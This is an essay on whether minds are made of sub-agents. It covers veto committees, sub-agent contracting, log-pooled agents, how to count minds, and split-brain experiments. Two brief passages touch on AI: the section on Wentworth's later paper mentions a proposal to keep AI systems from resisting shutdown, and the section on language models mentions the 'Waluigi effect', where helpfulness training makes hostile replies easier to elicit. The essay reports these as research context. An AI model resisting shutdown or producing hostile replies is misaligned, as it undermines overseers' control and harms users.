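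This is good evidence that no part of the brain values only immediate rewards. But several systems could still feed into one region that adds up their contributions, so it isn't evidence against every kind of division. Even if McClure's team had been right, that wouldn't have shown that there were two agents. Two regions that weigh rewards differently are two subsystems, and a person may use both to make a decision. To be a sub-agent, a region would at least have to use information about the world to get what it values.

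### A committee with vetoes

Another argument for inner agents starts from someone who won't switch at all, rather than someone who switches too readily, as in preference reversal. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) imagines a diner who won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one.

Suppose someone who has a pepperoni pizza won't swap it for mushroom, even with a free olive on top, and when she has mushroom, she won't swap it for pepperoni with an olive. She isn't indifferent between the two, because then a small bonus like the olive would be enough to make her swap. Her preferences are incomplete, which means that for some pair of options she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. No single utility function, which gives every option a number and has her always choose the higher one, can describe her. If the two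 pizzas had different numbers, she would swap the lower for the higher, and if they had the same number, she would swap either one for the other with an olive.

Wentworth points out that a committee could easily behave like this. Suppose one member cares only about having pepperoni, the other cares only about having mushrooms, and either can veto a swap that makes her worse off.

| Pizza | First member's utility | Second member's utility |
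|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The committee will swap cheese for any of the others, and will swap either single topping for both. But the first member vetoes swapping pepperoni for mushroom, and the second vetoes swapping mushroom for pepperoni. Nobody can exploit this committee by charging it a small fee for each swap in a series that ends where it began. Every swap it pays for makes at least one member better off and neither worse off, so no series of these swaps can return it to its starting point.

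In general, if a chooser's preferences never run in a circle and there are finitely many options, some committee with vetoes will make all the same swaps. One such committee has a member for every ranking of the options that respects the chooser's preferences. The members all agree with any preference she has, and when she has no preference between two options, some members rank them one way and some the other, so somebody vetoes a swap in either direction. Usually a much smaller committee will do. Mathematicians call the smallest possible number of members the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

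Wentworth extends this to choosers whose preferences depend on how they got where they are. His example is someone who prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if he has come from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as two different states, which the traveller can never choose between, and then finds a committee for the enlarged list of states. The behaviour of financial markets also depends on their history. Two markets with identical prices can later behave differently because different traders hold the wealth, and the traders won't give it to one another for nothing. Since people's choices also seem to depend on their history, Wentworth conjectures that human behaviour approximates that of a committee of constantly negotiating agents.

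The market is a good case because we already know it consists of traders. Each has her own account and plans, and she still wants things after the market closes. The diner's two members have nothing comparable. We know of them only because the diner won't swap, and they don't yet have any beliefs, since Wentworth left uncertainty for later work. The theorem shows only that the diner's refusals are the ones a committee would make.

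One undecided person would also make these refusals. She may not know whether she likes mushrooms, or may not think the choice is worth working out, so she may stick with what she has.

### Which committee?

Even if we knew that the chooser was a committee, the refusals wouldn't tell us how its members rank the options. Suppose a chooser never exchanges any of three options, *x*, *y* and *z*, for another. It could be a committee with one member who ranks them *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst and another who ranks them *z*, *y*, *x*. The two disagree about every pair, so one of them always vetoes the exchange. But members who rank the options *y*, *x*, *z* and *z*, *x*, *y* also disagree about every pair, so their committee would refuse the same exchanges.

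| Proposed swap | Who vetoes it in the first committee | Who vetoes it in the second committee |
|---|---|---|
| *x* for *y* | the *xyz* member | the *zxy* member |
| *y* for *x* | the *zyx* member | the *yxz* member |
| *x* for *z* | the *xyz* member | the *yxz* member |
| *z* for *x* | the *zyx* member | the *zxy* member |
| *y* for *z* | the *xyz* member | the *yxz* member |
| *z* for *y* | the *zyx* member | the *zxy* member |

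The difference matters if we want to know what the members are like. In the first committee, *y* is the natural compromise because it is everybody's second choice, whereas in the second the compromise is *x*. A therapist trying to reconcile the parts of this person would give different advice depending on which committee she assumed, and she could not work out the right committee from anything the person had ever chosen.

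Observing more kinds of choice would help a little. Suppose each member likes her second choice nearly as much as her first, and the chooser holds a ticket that gives her *x* or *z* on the toss of a coin. Both members of the first committee would exchange it for *y*, but in the second committee, the member who ranks *y* last would refuse. Yet no choice could reveal a third member whose utilities were the average of the other two's. A swap that leaves neither of them worse off can't leave her worse off either, so she would never veto a swap that both of them would accept. Choices may therefore rule out some committees, but we can't use them to determine how many members there are.

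We could settle the matter if we could act on one member without the other. If a surgeon silenced the *xyz* member of the first committee, the remaining member would exchange *x* for *y*. If the surgeon silenced the *yxz* member of the second committee, the remaining member would refuse that exchange and accept the reverse. If there had never been a committee, we would have no reason to expect the surgery to produce a steady new ranking. If only one member learned that the mushrooms had gone off, and only the choices attributed to that member changed, this would be evidence that it had beliefs as well as preferences.

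Wentworth looks forward to evidence of this kind. He bets that a future scan of all the connections in someone's brain would show several processes pursuing different goals and negotiating, rather than one process pursuing one goal. When a reader objected that the theorem seemed too weak to support a theory of the mind, he suggested that evolution would find committees easier to improve. Most random changes to a system that isn't a committee will make it waste resources by going in circles, he argued, while changes to a committee's members leave it efficient. This is a reasonable guess, but it depends on brains having started out as something like committees with vetoes, which is what we wanted to find out.

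### Would the members make a deal?

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind about part of the argument. The occasion was the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to give AI systems incomplete preferences so that they wouldn't resist being shut down. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, Wentworth credits Nate Soares with persuading him that a committee with vetoes is wasteful, because its members could do better by making a contract with each other.

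In the example, again about pizza, John gives mushroom a utility of 2, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1, while David gives them 1, 2 and 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Half the time they are holding mushroom when someone offers anchovy, and half the time they are holding anchovy when someone offers pepperoni. With the vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which gives John 1.5 on average and David 2. If both promise beforehand to give up these vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises John's average to 2 and David's to 2.5.

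If the second kind of offer is much more common than the first, David gives up anchovy too often and the deal is bad for him. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. If three offers in four are of pepperoni for anchovy, John gives up his veto for certain, but David gives up his with a probability of only one third. They then end up with anchovy as often as before, and the only difference is that pepperoni replaces mushroom, a change they both like.

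After the contract, John and David together have a complete ranking and behave like a single person with one utility function. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that committees with this sort of gap in their preferences will tend to close it. If that is right, behaviour is an even worse guide to whether a chooser is one agent or several, because a committee looks like one indecisive person before it reaches agreement and one decisive person afterwards.

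Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their argument. Their members ignore the future when they accept or refuse a swap, but think about it carefully when they sign the contract. The members must also expect the same offers, since otherwise they may not agree on fair odds for the lottery. It also isn't obvious what would make one part of a smoker keep a promise to another part, whereas John could take David to court, or at least refuse to share another pizza with him.

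Sami Petersen objected that the contract shows only what the members would gain. He had proved that someone with incomplete preferences can plan ahead by a rule that never leaves her with a plan she likes less than an available alternative. He therefore asked for a case in which the chooser herself, rather than negotiators inside her, had reason to restrict her own future choices. On his argument, one person in the pizza example could plan to accept both swaps because she prefers the overall result, while still having no preference between anchovy and the other two. She would get the same benefit without a contract. So if we see somebody give up her habit of refusing, we still can't tell whether her parts have reached an agreement or she has planned ahead.

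### Agents made of agents

With these models, one starts with a chooser and looks for members who would explain its choices. One could also start with the members and ask when they together form an agent. Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, has called for a general theory of this, which he calls a theory of hierarchical agency. It would cover companies and their departments, states and their citizens, and possibly minds and their parts. He wants it to describe the whole and its parts with the same kind of mathematical object, so that it can be reapplied to the parts of the parts. It should also allow the levels to have different beliefs, and to have aims concerning each other, as when a company wants its staff to be more loyal. Kulveit counts something as an agent if treating it as one helps to predict it, a test he takes from Dennett.

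One reader replied that a human mind is a very poor example. He thought the idea of a mind made of agents appeals much more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists, and that describing a mind this way is possible but not very useful. The challenge is fair, and Dennett's test makes it more specific. A sales department's own targets and information are often a better guide to what it will do than the company's are. Someone who thinks minds are like companies should be able to name a part of a person for which the same is true.

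Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a theory with the feature Kulveit wanted most. Every agent, large or small, is a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent that likes noodles, for example, gives noodles a high probability. An agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, a choice that Lee and colleagues base on how engineers train language models. The theory combines agents by logarithmic pooling, which raises each agent's probability for an outcome to a power representing that agent's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across all outcomes. For two agents of equal weight, this means taking the square root of the product of their probabilities and then rescaling.

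An agent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the combined distribution than under its own. Lee and colleagues prove that two agents with different distributions can't both benefit when there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose one agent gives tea a probability of 0.9 and coffee 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Any combination of the two makes tea less likely than 0.9 and more likely than 0.6. Both agents favour tea, so the first loses and the second gains. If one had favoured tea and the other coffee, both would have lost.

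With three outcomes, everybody can gain. Suppose one agent gives noodles a probability of 0.90, pizza 0.09 and curry 0.01, and the other gives noodles 0.90, pizza 0.01 and curry 0.09. The square root of 0.09 × 0.01 is 0.03, so before rescaling the combination gives 0.90, 0.03 and 0.03. Dividing by their sum, 0.96, makes noodles 93.75 per cent likely and the other two about 3 per cent each. Each agent's expected utility rises from about −0.358 to −0.318. If the two had simply averaged their probabilities, noodles would have stayed at 90 per cent, with pizza and curry at 5 per cent each, and each agent's expected utility would have fallen to about −0.445. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit some members without harming others. They compare averaging to picking a member at random and letting her decide for everyone.

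Both agents gain here because each would be happiest with noodles every time, and the combination chooses noodles more often than either did alone. But each could have had that benefit without joining, by choosing noodles more consistently. The gain from joining comes partly from becoming more decisive, so it is a doubtful sign that two agents belong together.

Some of the other theorems show that certain sets of agents can't all gain from combining, whatever weight each one gets, and that an agent can gain by joining a group while one of its own parts loses. For example, joining a running club might be good for someone but not for the part of her that likes to sleep. So even on this theory, one can't infer how the parts are doing from how the whole is doing.

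The theory also allows any agent to be divided into any number of different sub-agents. Take someone equally likely to choose tea, coffee or juice. She could be an equal combination of one agent that gives them probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 and another that gives them 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, because the square root of the product of the two agents' probabilities is 2/7 for each drink. She could also be a combination of 2/7, 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7, 1/7, 4/7. Like the two committees with vetoes, each pair ranks the drinks in opposite orders, the first with coffee in the middle and the second with tea.

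Requiring every member to gain rules out some divisions, but it can't single out the true one. It rules out both of the divisions just given, since Lee and colleagues show that no agent gains by joining a combination that treats all outcomes alike. But in the noodle example, we could make the first agent slightly fonder of pizza and the second slightly less fond of it, so that their combination stayed the same. If the change is small enough, both agents still gain, and there are infinitely many such changes.

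This affects what Lee and colleagues conclude about language models. Users have noticed that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to get hostile replies out of it, which some call the Waluigi effect, after a Nintendo villain. In the theory, if a helpful component gains weight while the model's overall behaviour hardly changes, either other components on the helpful side must lose weight or a component that pulls the other way must gain some. The arithmetic is sound, but which component is the opponent depends on how one divides the model. Lee and colleagues accept that their components needn't correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona, and describe the components' names as heuristic.

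Richard Ngo, the third of them, seems to want more than a probability distribution from a real sub-agent. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, a set of personal notes published online, records his suggestion that a sub-agent must be aware of its situation, so that it can respond strategically to the world around it. The pizza committee's members don't meet that condition, because they only compare two pizzas and say no.

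## When is a part distinct enough to count as a mind?

Part of a person can respond to its surroundings without seeming distinct enough to count as a mind. Suppose a woman who moved house last month drives home from work while arguing with a colleague about pensions. She stops at the red lights, lets a cyclist pass and parks outside her old house. She hasn't forgotten that she moved, but while she talked, something steered her to the old address and responded to its surroundings on the way, much as Richard Ngo asks of a sub-agent. One could say that part of her believed she still lived there, but hardly anyone would count that part as a separate mind.

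Philosophers have suggested, or taken for granted, at least five criteria for whether that part is a third mind. It might need to have information that the rest of her can't use, answer to its own standard of consistency, control some behaviour by itself, or have a point of view that includes a representation of itself. Or it might be enough that we predict her better if we attribute separate beliefs to the part. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) note in *Counting subjects* that people normally assume there is one conscious individual per animal. Anyone who adopts one of these criteria has to be ready to drop that assumption if some animal turns out to contain two things that meet the criterion.

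### Information that doesn't get through

Two parts are separate in their information to the extent that neither can use what the other knows in its own inferences. The driver can't reason from her colleague's salary, for example, until the colleague tells her what it is. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, start from the idea that whether there is one mind or two depends on how information passes between the parts. On this view, there are two minds if the signals carry little information and the recipient must do a lot of work before they affect her opinions, and one if the signals are fast, carry a lot of information and go straight to the centres that control thought and movement.

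For ten minutes the driver met this criterion in both directions. Her steering used the colour of each traffic light, but she couldn't have told her colleague how many were red. She could have recited her new address at any moment, but it had no effect on her steering. An edge detector in the visual system is cut off far more permanently, and it isn't a mind either. Separation of information shows where one part ends and another begins, but not that both parts are minds.

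### Whose contradiction is it?

The philosopher Carol Rovane draws the boundary of a mind around the attitudes that have to fit together. If the driver believes that the shop shuts at six and that she can buy milk there at seven, she needs to resolve the conflict. If she believes the first and her colleague believes the second, one of them is wrong about the shop, but neither has reasoned badly.

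Rovane argues in *The Bounds of Agency* that a person exists wherever there is a commitment to achieving overall rational unity within a rational point of view. *Group Agency and Individualism* (Rovane, 2014) defines such a point of view as the thoughts that together form the proper basis for deliberating from it. This definition doesn't mention a brain or a body, so a person need not be the size of a human being. When several people deliberate and act as one, the thoughts they contribute belong to the group's point of view, and each of them is left with a point of view smaller than a human being's. A single human being can also contain several persons, according to Metapsychology's review of *The Bounds of Agency*, when parts of that human being pursue their own unifying projects and each part is committed to the norms of rationality. Rovane holds that nature never provides this unity and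 that achieving it always takes effort and will.

Imagine a doctor who prescribes only treatments backed by good trials, but who also writes horoscopes, reasoning carefully from the position of Saturn. If she is embarrassed when a patient points out the conflict, she was committed to one consistent view of the world and had fallen short of it. But suppose she sincerely says that the premises she uses in astrology have no bearing on her work as a doctor, and keeps up both projects for years on that basis. Rovane would then have grounds for counting two persons. Most people would see one doctor with a strange sideline, who relies on much of the same everyday knowledge in both jobs. Rovane could answer that two points of view may share some thoughts, but it is still odd that the number of persons should depend on whether the conflict embarrasses the doctor.

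Rovane was defining persons, and her criterion also misleads if we use it to count minds. A two-year-old and a dog both have minds, but neither is committed to making all its attitudes consistent. A mind's attitudes need only fit together well enough for an observer to make sense of them, which is roughly what Davidson asked of his mental parts.

### What the termites lack

Dennett and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compared the brain to a termite colony. A colony builds elaborate mounds, organises foraging expeditions and raids its neighbours, although each termite only goes about its own business and none has a master plan. We find it useful to talk as if something were in charge of the colony. Dennett thought the inner self was a similar fiction, and that the running story people tell themselves about what they think and do has no author in the brain.

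Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, agrees that nobody will find a little captain in the brain, but denies that people are organised like termites. She compares a person to a ship that steers by a map, with the crew and instruments counted as part of the ship. Crew members take sightings and readings, and a computer uses them to work out the ship's position and move a model ship to that place on the map. The computer then compares this position with the destination, evaluates different routes and issues an order, such as to head due north. The crew carries out the order, takes new readings and starts again. In Ismael's example, the crew can be automatons who obey orders without understanding them. The ship's position would then appear only on the map, and no inner captain would read the map.

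She contrasts this with two other arrangements. A ship organised like a termite colony would have no map. Each instrument would drive its own piece of machinery, so a depth gauge might slow the engine in shallow water while a compass adjusted the rudder, and the ship's course would be the combined result. In the arrangement Ismael attributes to Dennett, the ship has a map and works out orders from it, but the machinery runs without ever receiving them.

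We could tell the three ships apart by moving the model ship ten miles east on the map. On the navigating ship, the rudder, the engine and the lookouts would all go wrong together, because everyone would be acting on the same mistake. On the ship with the useless orders, the orders would be wrong but the ship would keep its course. The ship without a map would have no model to move.

A map also lets a ship respond to more than what is in front of it. The same lighthouse may be a reason to turn left on the way out and right on the way home. Ismael grants that termites and simple robots do a great deal without such a map, and that people often don't need one either. She also grants that Dennett sometimes gives the inner story a real role in controlling behaviour, so her criticism applies to only part of his work.

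Ismael names three things that turn a crowd into one agent. The crowd's information has to be brought into one frame of reference, as when a detective realises that the bang one witness heard and the flash another saw were the same shot. Conflicting reports and proposals have to be resolved into a single verdict, as a court turns the votes of nine judges into one opinion. And the members have to act on that verdict. Termites constantly influence one another, but a colony never reaches a verdict that its members then carry out.

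Ismael was asking what unites parts, but we could use the same features to tell them apart. A part has separate control of action if its own information and aims can start, guide and stop some behaviour whatever the rest decides. The part of the driver that was steering had this for a while, since it controlled her hands and feet while another part controlled what she said about pensions. But the gut has it too, since its own network of neurons can keep food moving even after a surgeon has cut its nerves to the brain, yet nobody attributes a mind to it. Two minds can also lack separate control. In some airliners the computer adds the two pilots' stick inputs together, so if one pulls back exactly as far as the other pushes forward, the inputs cancel out. Each pilot still has a mind, although neither has separate control of the plane at that moment.

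A part has a point of view if it represents the world from its own position and represents itself as being in that position. A robot vacuum cleaner does this in a modest way. It maps the flat, tracks its position on the map and returns to its charger when the battery runs low. A newborn baby probably has no representation of herself, though she has a much better claim to a mind.

The criterion is especially hard to apply to parts that share a body. The driver's steering kept track of where the whole woman was, and that same woman was talking about pensions. Two parts could each have a map that shows the same person. This possibility matters to Elizabeth Schechter's account of patients with divided brains.

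### The price of a second set of beliefs

Dennett's general test for patterns also offers a way to decide whether a part should be credited with beliefs of its own. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) shows six rectangles of 900 dots each. A program made all six by printing five black bars on a white background and scrambling some of the dots. Describing a rectangle by listing every dot as black or white takes 900 bits. It usually takes fewer bits to give the rule, "ten black, ten white, and so on", and then list the dots that break it. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so nine exceptions take about 90. More scrambling makes the list longer, and in the most scrambled rectangle the rule saves nothing.

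Dennett proposed that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description. He held that beliefs are real in this way, like the pattern in a stockbroker's movements that his imagined Martians missed.

We can ask in the same way whether a second set of beliefs saves more bits than it takes to describe. The figures in this example are invented. A woman reads a novel aloud while her hand sorts 100 photographs of faces into two trays. She says she is sorting at random, and nothing else she believes or wants helps predict which tray the next photograph will go into. With one set of beliefs, then, we can do no better than chance, and recording her responses takes one bit each, or 100 bits.

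Now a theorist suggests that part of her recognises her old schoolmates and wants to put them in the left tray. With this second set of beliefs and wants he gets 95 per cent of the responses right. Recording what happened now only means recording where he went wrong, which is cheaper because mistakes are rare. The cost per response is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits,

or about 29 bits for all 100. The second set saves 71 bits, so it earns its place if the theorist can describe it in fewer than 71.

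In a code with 32 symbols, each character takes 5 bits, so he has room for 14 characters. The note "school left" has 11 characters, which take 55 bits. Adding the 29 bits for the mistakes gives 84, so he has saved 16 bits.

He can't save any bits by inventing a new wish for every photograph, such as a sudden desire to see this one on the right. The wishes would predict every response perfectly, but specifying them takes one bit per photograph, which adds up to the 100 bits he started with. Blaming a rival part whenever someone's behaviour doesn't fit has the same problem. He also can't give her whole sequence of responses a short private name. Dennett points out that names have to belong to a general system, and a system with a name for every possible sequence of 100 responses would need names 100 bits long.

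A description takes the same number of bits however often we use it. If the second set took 200 bits to describe, it would save more bits than it used only after about 280 photographs, so 100 would be too few. A part that appears only once or twice will therefore rarely save enough bits to justify describing it.

The comparison must also use the best description of the woman as one mind. She may know what she is doing and be teasing the experimenter. In that case, one set of beliefs and wants, including the wish to tease, predicts her behavior just as well.

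"School left" doesn't mention beliefs, and could equally describe a reflex that sends the hand left at the sight of certain faces. Beliefs are a better explanation than reflexes only if they cover many kinds of behaviour, as Bennett argued about animals looking for food. Suppose the hand also underlines the schoolmates' names in a list, dials their numbers and pushes away a letter that insults one of them. Describing all four behaviours as separate reflexes, at 55 bits each, would take 220 bits. If the theorist can cover all four with beliefs and aims that take 120 bits to describe, he has a reason to talk about beliefs.

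Dennett describes a case in which predictive success doesn't settle which of two interpretations is right. Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella, and they agree about most but not all of what she believes and wants. Each predicts her well over the years and dismisses his failures as noise. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, with no pattern that either could use to improve his predictions. They can disagree even about whether she will kill herself, and Dennett held that even then there need be no deeper fact that makes one interpretation the true one. If Brown attributed two sets of beliefs to Ella and Jones attributed one, the criterion wouldn't settle how many believers there are.

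### An orbiting computer and 200 robots

Schwitzgebel and Nelson doubt that there is always an answer to how many minds a system contains. They adapt a machine from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* (2013) and call it an ancillary mind. A computer named Aleph orbits a planet, in constant contact with ten platoons of twenty humanlike robots on the surface. The robots are labelled A1 to J20. Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume that computers can be conscious and that consciousness depends on how a system works and handles information.

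If Aleph does all the thinking and the robots only send it pictures and sound, there is presumably one mind with many eyes and ears. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only passes on messages, there are presumably 200 minds, one for each robot. If both think, the number depends on how they are connected. If they exchange only limited signals that each side has to interpret, there are 201 minds. If the connection is so fast and direct that it hardly matters whether a thought occurs in a robot or in Aleph, there is one mind spread across all of them.

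Schwitzgebel and Nelson are interested in the cases in between. For example, Platoon A looks at a field of red and blue flowers. Sixteen of its robots judge that half the flowers are blue, and four judge that 70 per cent are. Aleph might go with the majority or take the weighted average of 54 per cent. If it goes with the majority and sends the result back to the robots, the four dissenters might accept it or settle on 60 per cent.

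Robot A1 then plans to pick flower 1, just as a plan to pick flower 2 arrives from Aleph. Each plan has a strength, say 3.4 for the robot's and 2.6 for Aleph's, and the robot carries out the stronger one, regardless of its source. Or the two might compromise: if A1 ranks the flowers 1, 3, 4, 2 and Aleph ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1, the robot might pick flower 3, which both rank second. Some of the system's memories might even be written on the robots' bodies or kept in a cabin, and Aleph might be unable to tell whether a memory came from there or from inside a robot.

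There may be no answer to whether this is one mind that is undecided about a flower or two minds negotiating. The argument for this starts with a version of the system that is clearly 201 minds and adds connections one tiny step at a time until it is clearly one. It would be surprising if a single extra connection turned 201 minds into one, so some systems in between have no definite number of minds. Schwitzgebel and Nelson take the argument from Luke Roelofs, who imagined joining two brains one nerve connection at a time.

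The number of minds can be indefinite even if we know all the facts. There is definitely at least one mind in the system, but there is no fact about whether there is only one. Besides one or 201, there could also be 202, if the whole system has a mind in addition to Aleph's and the robots', or ten, one per platoon. The number would matter a good deal to anyone dealing with the system. If robot A3 makes a promise, they would need to know whether she is the only one bound by it. If she jumps into a volcano on Aleph's instructions, they would need to know whether someone has killed herself on another's orders or someone has given up a limb.

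The argument assumes that connection determines whether there is one mind or many. It also assumes that vague words have no exact cutoffs. Some philosophers think instead that a pile of sand becomes a heap at an exact number of grains, though nobody can know what it is. They could also say that several minds become one at an exact but unknowable number of connections.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, try to show that the conclusion doesn't depend on one theory of consciousness. For example, according to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to its other systems. But the breadth of the broadcast can vary. Some information might reach 85 per cent of those systems, and some might reach only one cluster. A machine could have one workspace that serves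 all its systems badly, two that overlap, or anything in between.

### Must the number be whole?

If the robots and Aleph always make up a definite number of minds, then at some point adding a single connection must change that number, whether or not the system also starts to work very differently.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson use the name "Phase Transition View" for the idea that connecting minds gradually can produce a sudden change, as a beam bends a little more with each added weight and then snaps. They accept that this could be true of some systems, but they see no reason why every way of connecting minds should produce such a jump, or why the jump should come exactly where the number of minds changes. They add that jumps in nature are rarely perfectly sharp, and that even freezing water passes through intermediate states.

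A defender could point to systems in which gradually increasing connection has a sudden effect. Two metronomes on a movable board, for example, fall into step only once the board passes on enough of their motion. Perhaps two planners who share a body likewise either ignore each other or quickly settle on one plan, because anything in between would leave them stuck. That makes sudden transitions more plausible in brains, which evolution has shaped to act promptly. But the claim that minds must always come in whole numbers fails if there is even one exception, and the robots look like one. If the strengths of their plans determine what they do, each extra connection could give Aleph's plans slightly more weight, without the system ever having to change suddenly.

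The alternative is that the number of minds changes even though the way the system works hardly does. On the most attractive version of this view, which Schwitzgebel and Nelson call Discrete Phenomenal Realism, there are sharp facts about experience. Either there is something it is like to be A1, separately from the others, or there isn't. The reasoning is that there can't be a halfway case, because having even partial experience is already having experience.

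Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that two almost identical systems would then differ enormously, since one would contain 201 streams of experience and the other only one. Yet the robots would give practically the same answers to every question about their minds, and none would say that it had just split into 201 pieces.

The defender can reply that we should expect the robots' silence, because the machinery that produces their answers has barely changed, and so their silence isn't evidence about what they experience. But if nothing a system says or does could reveal how many minds it contains, we lose our reason for thinking that a conversation between two people involves two minds.

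The defender can give a better reply using integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness that always gives a whole number of conscious subjects. Roughly, the theory measures how far a system's parts work as a whole, and when candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest score is conscious. A tiny change can therefore make one big system conscious instead of 201 small ones. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find lines this sharp implausible, but a single vote can also decide who becomes mayor. The theory shows that a continuous measure can give a whole number of subjects, though not that experience follows this rule.

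In their other argument, which concerns overlapping minds, Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine 200 robots that do nearly all their thinking in one shared box. Each robot has 999,999 experiences that arise in the box and one that arises in its own body, such as a barely noticeable circle at the edge of its vision. A switch can turn these private experiences off. If turning them off merges the 200 minds into one, then flipping the switch back and forth changes the number of minds between 200 and one while almost nothing changes in anyone's experience. If there are still 200 minds, they all have exactly the same experiences, produced by the same processors, and it is hard to say what makes them different minds.

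The defender can borrow an example from the later paper, where Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} are two sets, but erasing the 1 and the 4 leaves only one. If a mind is just a set of experiences that occur together, the prankster's switch needn't be any more mysterious than this. They object that, on this way of counting, a creature that is one subject in every practical respect becomes two as soon as a single faint experience fails to join the rest. This objection seems right if "mind" means something that plans, promises and remembers. It is less convincing if the word means only a bundle of experiences, because then even a small difference is enough to make two bundles distinct.

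*The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* could also help some defenders, but not those who think the sharp facts are physical, because it gives a reason to reject physicalism. It argues that if consciousness is physical, it is hard to avoid the absurd result that many subjects near you have almost the same experiences as you. For instance, your brain without one particular neuron is a physical thing very like your whole brain. A sharp fact about experience could pick out one of these candidates.

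Many people will still find it impossible to imagine being an indefinite number of minds. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that nobody should expect to, because we would have to imagine one overall experience for something that doesn't have one. We also can't imagine in one experience what it is like for the driver to see the road and for her colleague to taste a mint, but both experiences occur. So our failure to imagine such minds is weak evidence that they are impossible. This reply doesn't show that they are possible, and for that Schwitzgebel and Nelson rely on the argument from gradual connection.

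### Explaining a part without counting it

Suppose Aleph orders A1 to walk straight ahead, but A1 steps to one side because her own camera has picked up a hole. We can explain the step by saying that she saw the hole and wanted to avoid it. This explanation is equally good whether the system contains 201 minds, contains one, or there is no fact about how many it contains.

The explanation needs A1 to have information that the rest of the system lacks or isn't using, and enough control for that information to affect what she does. Her attitudes must be consistent enough to favor one action over another. The explanation must also predict enough to justify its complexity, compared with both the best account of the system as one mind and a plain account of A1's machinery. Any part that meets these conditions is a sub-agent. It doesn't need the commitment to overall consistency that Rovane describes,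 or to think of itself as a separate part.

To count as a sub-mind, a part needs a broad and lasting body of attitudes that it can bring to bear on each other and on new situations, as Ismael's ship uses everything on its map to set its course. One or two beliefs that happen to explain a step are not enough. Having its own point of view matters here, and there may be no sharp line between parts that qualify and parts that don't. A part would be more like a person if it represented itself as distinct from the other parts and held itself to its own standard of consistency, but dogs and babies have minds without doing at least the second.

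The part of the driver that steers is at best a sub-agent. If it only repeated the turns she had made every evening for years, habit explains them more simply than a belief about where she lives. If a road was closed and it found an unfamiliar way round to the old house while she went on talking, there would be some reason to attribute that belief to it. Even then, it would have had only one goal, and it would have stopped as soon as her colleague asked where they were going.

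## Do split-brain patients have two minds?

Half of a divided brain is the best-known candidate for a mind inside a person, and it can stay separate for much longer than the part of the driver that steered. The corpus callosum is a thick band of nerve fibres that joins the brain's left and right hemispheres. Surgeons have cut it in people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures spreading from one hemisphere to the other, and in some patients they have also cut smaller connections nearby. Researchers call both groups split-brain patients, although deeper connections between the hemispheres remain after either operation.

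At first, cutting the callosum seemed to have no effect on the mind. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, reports that a neurologist who examined the patients of the 1940s found very little effect, and that a neurophysiologist joked in 1949 that the callosum's only demonstrable function was to spread seizures. Then in 1962 a psychologist gave a new patient, Bill Jenkins, coloured blocks to arrange in a pattern. Jenkins pushed them around with both hands and scored zero. Joseph Bogen, a young neurosurgeon, suggested using one hand at a time, and Jenkins soon succeeded with his left hand alone. The psychologist objected that people were supposed to use both hands. Schechter explains that the psychologist was trying to test Jenkins, while Bogen and a graduate student, Michael Gazzaniga, were trying to test Jenkins's right hemisphere.

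### The chicken and the shovel

When someone looks at the centre of a clock face, the numbers 1 to 5 are to the right of her gaze and 7 to 11 are to the left. Each eye sees all of them, but the fibres from each eye divide on their way into the brain, so information from each side of her view goes first to the opposite hemisphere. The hemispheres normally then share this information through the corpus callosum. Each hemisphere also has main control of the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere produces speech.

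Experimenters show a picture to only one hemisphere of a split-brain patient by asking her to look at a dot and then flashing the picture to one side of it. In the experiments that *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* describes, the flash lasts 100 milliseconds, too short for her to move her eyes and bring the picture into the other half of her view.

Roger Sperry used this method in the 1960s to show a patient a dollar sign on the left and a question mark on the right. The patient said he had seen a question mark. Sperry then had him close his eyes and use his left hand to draw what he had seen. The patient drew a dollar sign but, before opening his eyes, said without hesitation that he had drawn the question mark.

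Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux reported the most famous result in 1978. They showed a teenage patient known as P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures on cards in front of him. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had received the images of the claw and both cards, but not the snow scene. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes up reasons for whatever the person finds himself doing.

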